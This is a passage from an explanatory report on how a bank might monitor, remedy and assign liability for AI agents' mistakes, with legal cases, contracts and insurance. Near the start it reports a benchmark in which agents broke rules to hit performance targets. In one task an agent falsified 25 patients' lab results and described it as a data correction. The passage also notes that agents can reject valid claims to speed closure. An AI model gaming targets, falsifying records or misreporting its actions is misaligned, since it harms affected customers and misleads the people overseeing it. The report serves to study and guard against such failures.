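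An agent could learn to do this if its developer trained the model with a reward for fast closure. Larch's staff could produce the same result without training by trying several versions of the instructions and keeping the one that led to the fastest closure. Sometimes mentioning the target in the instructions is enough.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 40 simulated tasks in which a performance target conflicted with a rule. In one, the agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. One model altered the other 25 patients' lab results and called this a data correction. In an updated version with 12 models from 2025 and 2026, the share of runs with an intentional violation ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for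 Grok 4.20. Nine models broke rules in at least a quarter of their runs.

The researchers deliberately built loopholes into the tasks, so a bank should not expect these rates in ordinary work. Even the perfect score is compatible with failures in up to about 9% of similar scenarios.

When the researchers had the models assess their own runs afterward, seven of the 11 that had broken rules labelled at least 82% of their violations as unethical. A second model that checks the logs might therefore catch many such cases. Goss and colleagues suggest using "guardian agents" this way. But a second model might also miss the nurse's payslips, especially if it is given only the first agent's summary.

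Larch can detect a misleading target by pairing it with a measure that gets worse when the agent cheats:

| Target | How an agent could meet it badly | Paired measure |
|---|---|---|
| Close disputes faster | Reject valid claims | Share of rejections that a random recheck finds wrong |
| Reduce loan defaults | Refuse people who would repay | Approval rate among applicants who meet the written policy |
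| Refer fewer cases to staff | Guess in difficult cases | Error rate in cases the agent kept |
| Reduce appeals | Write letters that hide the right to appeal | Share of rejected customers who know they can appeal |

In the example above, wrongful rejections would rise from few or none to at least a quarter of all rejections. Checking even 50 rejections would almost certainly reveal the increase.

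### When the vendor changes the model

An agent that passed every test in March can behave differently in April if its vendor has replaced the model. Li and colleagues ran the same tasks on older and newer models from nine product families. The violation rate rose in four families and fell in five, although most changes were small enough to be chance. The two clearest increases were from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5, and from 40.0% for Grok 4.1 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Larch therefore can't assume that a newer model needs less testing.

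Before switching, Larch should run both versions on the same old cases and look at each decision that changed. Suppose each version gets 970 of 1,000 cases right. The new one may have fixed 20 of the old one's mistakes and made 20 new ones, all of them in files with two employers. It would then be much worse for people like the nurse, even though its overall accuracy was the same.

Goss and colleagues point out that banks often have little insight into a vendor's model updates. Larch's contract should require notice of a change, let the bank stay on the old version until it finishes testing the new one, and let it return to the old version if problems appear later. The daily run on old disputes may catch changes the vendor didn't announce.

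### What to do after finding a failure

Participants in the NIST workshops said it was often unclear what should happen once monitoring finds something unusual. Larch can settle this in advance.

| Larch finds | Response | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| One serious mistake | Find the cause and check 100 similar cases | Two working days |
| A second case with the same cause, or an unexplained 20% rise in rejections | Require an employee's approval for every rejection of that type | The same day |
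| Serious mistakes in several types of case, or logs too incomplete to investigate | Stop the agent and move its work to staff | At once |

The last response works only if staff can take over. Reuters reports that some banks are making backup plans to keep operating when they have to shut an agent down.

Larch must then find everyone the fault affected. If the nurse's complaint reveals the missing payslips, Larch should search for every file in which a customer uploaded payslips from two employers and the agent counted only one. Searching only refusals would miss people who got a smaller loan or a higher rate because of the fault. If the fault lasted four months, about 800 people with two employers applied in that time. Reviewing all their files at $25 each would cost $20,000, far less than the $120,000 in harm to the 40 people Larch wrongly refused.

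A company's first search for affected customers may miss some of them. In August 2018, Wells Fargo disclosed that a calculation error in its software had led it to wrongly deny, or fail to offer, mortgage modifications to about 625 customers, about 400 of whom had lost their homes. Three months later, it raised these figures to about 870 and 545. The faulty calculations went back to 2010. The software was not an AI agent, but the case shows that a bank can overlook wrongful refusals for years.

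Larch should reopen the affected cases itself instead of waiting for customers to apply again. It could offer the nurse the loan on the original terms and pay the extra interest she owed in the meantime. Even when Regulation B excuses a mistake in an adverse action notice, the lender must correct it as soon as possible after discovering it. Card networks often allow about 120 days for a chargeback, so if Larch discovers a wrongly rejected dispute after that, it may have to refund the cardholder from its own funds.

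Whether Larch must tell its regulator depends on the failure. US banks have 36 hours to report a serious computer-security incident after determining that one has occurred. This rule would cover an outage that locks many customers out of their accounts, but probably not a payslip error that affects ten people a month. The FCA's rules are broader and require British firms to disclose anything the regulator would reasonably expect to be told. Even if the US rule doesn't cover the payslip error, Larch should tell its examiner about it, because other banks may use the same model.

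### What examiners asked about in 2026

*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that in June, OCC and Federal Reserve examiners were asking banks whether AI systems could access or infer data beyond their authorised limits, whether vendors' subcontractors met the banks' own standards, and what the banks would do if a system failed. It says the examiners only wanted to understand how banks use AI. Lawyers told mortgage brokers to expect similar questions (Sexton, 2026, *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting*). By October, three US regulators were questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether the banks could control increasingly autonomous systems (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*).

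A bank could answer all of these questions well without knowing how many customers its agent had wrongly refused. The OCC's November framework comes closer to addressing that problem. According to Morrison Foerster, it suggests that a bank may base its thresholds and escalation on the possible consequences and how fast the system changes, and may cover incidents and customer remediation in its internal reports. An examiner could go further and ask when each known flaw began, when the bank found it and how many customers it had affected by then.

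### Timing the alarm

Supervisors could test monitoring directly by planting faults at several banks. Customers would still get the correct decisions, but the monitoring staff would see altered records in which, for example, the agent overlooked second payslips in ten files a month. The staff would know only that a test might happen, as with the planted disputes for reviewers. Supervisors would measure how many days each bank took to notice the fault, how many customers a real fault would have harmed by then and how many of the affected files the bank found. They should plant both sudden and slow faults, including some that affect only a small group of customers.

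The test would leave out complaints, because no customer would have anything to complain about. Supervisors could partly make up for this by collecting the start and discovery dates of real failures and publishing them without the banks' names.

The case for letting agents make more decisions after a successful trial would be stronger if banks usually found the ten-file fault within a few weeks. If they usually took a year to find it, Larch should not let an agent refuse loans on its own, even if the agent's average error rate is low.

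## Who answers when an agent gets it wrong

Suppose Larch Bank takes a year to notice that its loan agent overlooks second payslips. By then the nurse has paid about $1,200 in extra credit card interest. The cardholder whose claim the dispute agent wrongly rejected has paid $240 for a chair he never got. The loan officer can say he relied on the agent's summary, the bank can say a vendor built the agent, and the vendor can say another company trained the model.

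### What Larch owes its customers

Larch is the only one of these companies that either customer has dealt with. US regulators told banks in 2023 that using an outside vendor does not reduce a bank's own responsibility, so Larch can't satisfy an examiner by blaming the vendor.

The cardholder has a good claim. If Larch rejected his dispute without a reasonable investigation, it broke federal law. He can sue within a year for his loss and his lawyer's fees, plus an additional sum that usually ranges from $500 to $5,000. A lawyer might therefore take the case even though the dispute is over a $240 chair.

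The nurse lost more but has a weaker claim. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets her recover her losses, her lawyer's fees, and up to $10,000 in punitive damages, but only if Larch broke the Act. She could win if the agent discounted her second job because it was part-time, but if it only missed the payslips, Larch may owe her nothing. NCLC (2026) calls on lawmakers to hold creditors accountable for explaining AI refusals, but an accurate explanation would not entitle her to a refund of her interest.

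Even a customer with a good claim may struggle to bring it. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), for example, requires customers to take most disputes about its online service to private arbitration and to waive class actions. If Larch's terms did the same, each cardholder would have to show separately that the agent was flawed, even though the evidence would be the same for all of them.

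### The chatbot that promised a refund

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its AI system is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. It also linked to a page on the airline's website that contradicted this. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied six days after the death, but the airline refused to refund the difference. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

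Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "remarkable". The airline had not put it that way itself.

Rivers decided the case under the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation. A customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care and carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that they lost money by reasonably relying on that statement. He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees.

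The decision has little weight as precedent because it comes from a small claims tribunal in British Columbia, whose rulings don't bind other courts. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada mentioned contract terms that might have protected it but never produced them, so Rivers didn't have to decide whether a disclaimer would have worked. In an email exchange among academics, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Low (2024) asked whether such terms would hold up against a consumer. His colleague Steve Hedley called the ruling "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

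Two German courts have since ruled similarly. Two weeks after Moffatt, a court in Kiel held a business information service responsible for wrongly reporting that a company faced removal from the commercial register, although software had produced the report without human involvement. In 2025 a Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about how the campaign group Campact was funded.

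All three cases concern false statements, so they only partly help Larch's customers. The nurse never relied on the $3,600 income figure. But if the agent had told her that her loan was approved, and she had turned down another lender's offer, she could argue much as Moffatt did. The cardholder could too if the agent told him he didn't need to send more evidence and then rejected his claim for lack of it.

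### An executive's reasonable steps

British law also makes individual executives answerable. Under the Senior Managers regime, which has covered banks since 2016, a regulator must approve the people who run the main parts of the business, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA's statement on agents leaves these duties unchanged.

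Regulators can penalise a senior manager if they prove that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the part of the business where this happened, and that the manager did not take the steps someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach.

Suppose the head of lending at a London bank lets an agent refuse loans after a clean trial. In March she receives a report that the agent is overlooking applicants' second payslips, and she does nothing until September. She would struggle to defend that delay. If she had asked for error rates by customer group before the launch, chosen competent people to monitor the agent and acted on the report within days, she would probably have taken reasonable steps, even though the agent hurt some customers. The outcome would depend heavily on the agent's decision logs and the minutes of her meetings.

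An executive responsible for an AI agent couldn't defend herself by saying that she trusted the vendor. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. The bank's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, hadn't adequately checked a supplier's assurance that it was ready. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the safety of UK banks, fined him £81,620. The system didn't involve AI agents, but a bank that buys an agent relies on similar assurances.

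The regime gives executives a reason to prevent mistakes but does not compensate anyone, since fines go to the government. A customer of the London bank who wants compensation can complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers and can order the bank to pay. Her complaint may go to another AI agent first, since CeFPro Connect reports that NatWest is piloting agentic AI to speed up complaints handling.

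The US has no equivalent duty, though regulators can fine bankers or ban them from the industry. John Stumpf, the former chief executive of Wells Fargo, accepted a ban and a $17.5 million penalty in January 2020 over the bank's sales practices, more than three years after the scandal became public.

### One owner for each agent

An executive who answers for hundreds of systems needs someone closer to each agent. In Saxena's *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services*, a credit agent's product team owns the model, engineering owns the infrastructure and compliance owns the policy.

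When a customer challenges a decision, each team can credibly say that another is responsible. Saxena also describes payment agents that became high-risk through small changes whose combined effect nobody assessed.

At Larch, three teams could have contributed to the error even if each did its job properly. Engineering might have installed the document reader that dropped the second hospital's payslips. Product might have written the prompt instructing the agent to continue with whatever it found, and compliance might have approved a policy written for complete files.

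Larch can prevent this by giving each agent one owner, who is responsible for its results with customers, not for any single component. A register would list the owner, a deputy, the responsible executive, the vendor, the approved version and the actions the agent may take. No team could change the model, prompt, tools or limits without the owner's agreement. If the owner left, the agent would lose its authority to refuse customers until a successor had signed to take responsibility for it. The owner also needs a budget for testing and the power to stop the agent, or they would be blamed for failures they could do little to prevent.

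### Mobley v. Workday

The main American case testing a vendor's liability is about hiring. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, saying that employers using its screening tools had rejected him for more than 100 jobs and that the tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the main claims proceed. She reasoned that if employers had handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting candidates, it could be liable as their agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf.

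In May 2025 a federal court preliminarily allowed older applicants to join a collective age discrimination claim against Workday, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 a federal judge let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age-discrimination collective and refuse to certify wider classes, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports. The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that each employer switches on and configures the tools, and that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that used a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that did not. The court has not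 yet ruled on these arguments, and Judge Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

The nurse could try something similar against Larch's vendor. Regulation B defines a creditor as anyone who regularly takes part in credit decisions in the ordinary course of business. A vendor whose agent refuses applicants for dozens of banks might fit that definition, while one that only supplies income figures has a better defence. But she would still have to show that the vendor broke the credit law, and a missing payslip may not be a breach. For most customers, Mobley therefore matters mainly if an agent discriminates.

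### What the vendor's contract covers

If Larch compensates its customers, its contract determines how much it can recover.

| Clause | Common vendor position | What Larch should seek |
|---|---|---|
| Indemnity, a promise to cover the other side's losses | Covers copyright claims but not wrong decisions | Covers compensation and file reviews when the vendor's product caused the mistake |
| Liability cap | One year's fees | A higher cap for harm to customers |
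| Audit | A summary of the vendor's own tests | Access to logs and test results, and help with investigations |
| Model changes | The vendor may update at any time | The vendor pays for mistakes that an unannounced change causes |

Suppose Larch pays the vendor $100,000 a year, and the payslip fault lasts four months. Compensating 40 people at $3,000 each and reviewing 800 files costs $140,000. If the vendor's liability is capped at one year's fees, Larch recovers at most $100,000. If the vendor has excluded responsibility for the accuracy of the agent's output, Larch may recover nothing.

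The cap is also worth less when many banks use the same product, because a failure that harms customers at all of them can produce more claims than the vendor can pay. If fifty banks each claim $100,000 and the vendor has only $2 million, each bank gets $40,000.

Large banks can bargain for better terms, and EU rules require financial firms' contracts for critical technology services to include audit rights. A lender of Larch's size may have to accept the standard terms or find another vendor. The vendor often has little power over the model's developer, which typically disclaims responsibility for the model's output. The nurse has no contract with the developer either, and US negligence law generally doesn't compensate purely financial losses between strangers.

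### Why Europe's product law mostly misses lost money

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness, but must show that the product was defective and caused the harm.

However, it covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use for work. Under its preamble, purely financial loss and discrimination do not by themselves create liability. A family might have a claim if an agent wrongly closed their cloud storage account and destroyed their photos, but a Frankfurt borrower who paid extra interest or a shopper who lost a refund would not. The European Commission also proposed a directive to make it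 easier to sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

The GDPR may help the borrower more. It requires companies to keep personal data accurate and entitles people to compensation for financial losses caused by a breach. If a bank used an income of €3,600 when the payslips added up to €4,000, she could argue that it broke the accuracy rule. The bank would have to prove that it was in no way responsible. If its vendor had also broken the GDPR and shared responsibility for the harm, she could claim the full amount from either company, and the one that paid could recover the other's share. She would still have to prove that she lost the loan because of the wrong figure.

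### When the agent belongs to the customer

A different dispute, over customers' own agents, has drawn most of the attention in recent weeks. It covers cases where the cardholder's assistant orders the wrong $240 chair, but not cases where the bank's agent makes the mistake, such as when Larch's dispute agent then wrongly rejects his claim.

In autumn 2026 several US banks wrote terms that hold customers responsible for losses from their own agents. Wells Fargo's terms took effect on 24 November. According to *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026), the bank treats an agent's instructions as the customer's own "without further verification" and does not check what the agent does, even if somebody has manipulated it. Customers who withdraw an agent's permission must keep proof and show it on request. Colliander (2026) reports in *Bankerna* that the bank says it can't always see when a customer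 has withdrawn permission. Citi holds customers responsible even if someone hacks their AI tool, but its terms do not cover the bank's own agents.

The principle predates AI agents. Wells Fargo's May agreement already treated transactions as authorised if they were made by a person the customer had appointed, even if the customer "did not want or intend" them. However, customers can judge a relative's honesty much better than they can judge whether a language model will resist planted instructions.

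Federal law may override some of these terms. Regulation E limits consumers' losses from unauthorised transfers, typically to $50 if they report a lost card within two business days, and a contract can't waive that protection. But it generally doesn't cover transfers made by someone the customer gave access to, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The Consumer Bankers Association argues in a white paper that the limits may therefore not apply when a customer's agent exceeds its authority.

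Colliander notes that neither courts nor regulators have tested this. The regulation refers to a "person" who was given access, and software is not a person. But it also defines an unauthorised transfer as one initiated by a person other than the consumer, so a bank could reply that a mistake by software doesn't qualify. The customer's position is stronger if a thief steals his login from the assistant, because he never gave the thief access. Regulation E doesn't protect business accounts.

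Regulators have started to look at bank terms that put AI agent losses on customers. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (7 December 2026) reported that the issue was whether lenders were unfairly holding customers responsible. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (8 December 2026) reported that California was examining major banks' terms.

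The banks have a reasonable point, since they neither choose these agents nor control them. In January, Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warned that banks could end up "underwriting the risk" of agents' mistakes. Bill Demchak, PNC's chief executive, wants AI developers to bear responsibility too, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026). His bank would benefit from this, but developers are also better placed than customers to make an assistant safe.

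Larch is still responsible when its own agent refuses the nurse. Responsibility could be less clear if her assistant filled in the application and uploaded payslips from only one hospital. Larch's agent would then have read the file correctly, and the log of uploaded documents would show whose agent had failed.

### What insurers now exclude

Insurance could pay when a company can't, but insurers have begun to exclude AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. They apply to general liability policies, which mainly cover injury and property damage, so Larch would lose little cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and claims against directors. It would remove cover for almost any claim arising from the use of AI, which could include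 both of Larch's cases.

Insurers worry that one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once, but some specialists sell cover for AI failures. One product sold through Lloyd's of London since 2025 pays when a system performs worse than it did at the start. That might cover a bad update, but not the payslip fault if the agent had that fault from the first day. Larch should check its insurance policies before it lets an agent refuse anyone.

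### Who should pay first

Strict deployer responsibility would make Larch compensate customers for its agent's mistakes even if Larch had been careful. The alternative is to divide liability among the companies in the supply chain according to each one's part in the mistake.

| | Could it have prevented the nurse's loss? | Can it pay? | Can she reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larch | Yes, by comparing her income with her bank deposits | Yes | Yes |
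| Larch's executives | Yes, by paying for that check | Only modest sums | Mostly through a regulator |
| Vendor | Yes, if its document reader lost the payslips | Perhaps not, if many banks claim | With difficulty |
| Model developer | Partly, by making the model read documents better | Usually | With difficulty |
| The nurse | Only if Larch showed her the figure | She already has | – |

Larch does best for the nurse on all three counts. If she had to work out whether the prompt, the document reader or the model had failed, she would need records that only the companies hold and an expert to read them. Getting both would cost more than the $3,000 she lost.

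The case for sharing liability is that the vendor can often prevent a mistake more cheaply than its clients can. Suppose it could fix the payslip fault for $50,000, while each of its fifty client banks would need $30,000 to build its own check. If only the banks were liable and their contracts protected the vendor, the banks might spend a total of $1.5 million on a problem the vendor could fix for $50,000.

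It would be better for Larch to compensate the nurse in full and then recover the vendor's share, much as the GDPR allows. To protect small banks, legislators could stop vendors from excluding liability for faults that only vendors can fix. Vendors would raise their prices, and some might stop selling to small banks. Those are real drawbacks, but customers like the nurse now bear the losses from these faults without having agreed to.

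Strict responsibility would also make human review of refusals worth paying for. If 16 wrongly refused applicants a month each received $3,000, Larch would pay $48,000, or $40 for each of the 1,200 loans it makes. Reviewing a refusal costs $25 and gains Larch only $6 before that cost if it counts just its own lost profit. If Larch also had to compensate every wrongly refused applicant, the review would gain it $36.

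But the review would pay for itself only if about 63% of wrongly refused applicants received compensation, and many will never claim because they won't learn that the bank made a mistake. If only one in five claimed, Larch would have to pay each of them about $9,500 to keep the incentive the same. A duty to search for affected customers and pay them without waiting for a claim would be fairer, because the money would also reach those who never complained.

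### Tracing a few hundred failures

Courts will settle part of the legal question. The March hearing in Mobley may determine whether applicants can bring claims against a vendor as a group, and Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* says lawyers expect lawsuits over customers' agents. But the courts will interpret laws that predate such agents, and their rulings won't show who is best placed to prevent the harm.

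Supervisors could collect records of a few hundred agent failures from many companies. For each failure, investigators would record which change would have prevented it, which company could have made that change most cheaply, how many customers lost money, and how many got it back without suing. The records should cover insurers and retailers as well as banks, because retail customers have fewer places to complain than bank customers.

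If most failures came from prompts, permissions and missing checks that deployers control, making deployers pay would do the most good, because they are the ones who can prevent those failures. If many came from vendors' products and hurt customers of several companies at once, legislators would have good reason to let customers claim directly from vendors and to require vendors to hold enough money or insurance to pay. If most wrongly refused customers were never compensated, the first priority would be to make companies find and repay them, whoever bears the final cost.
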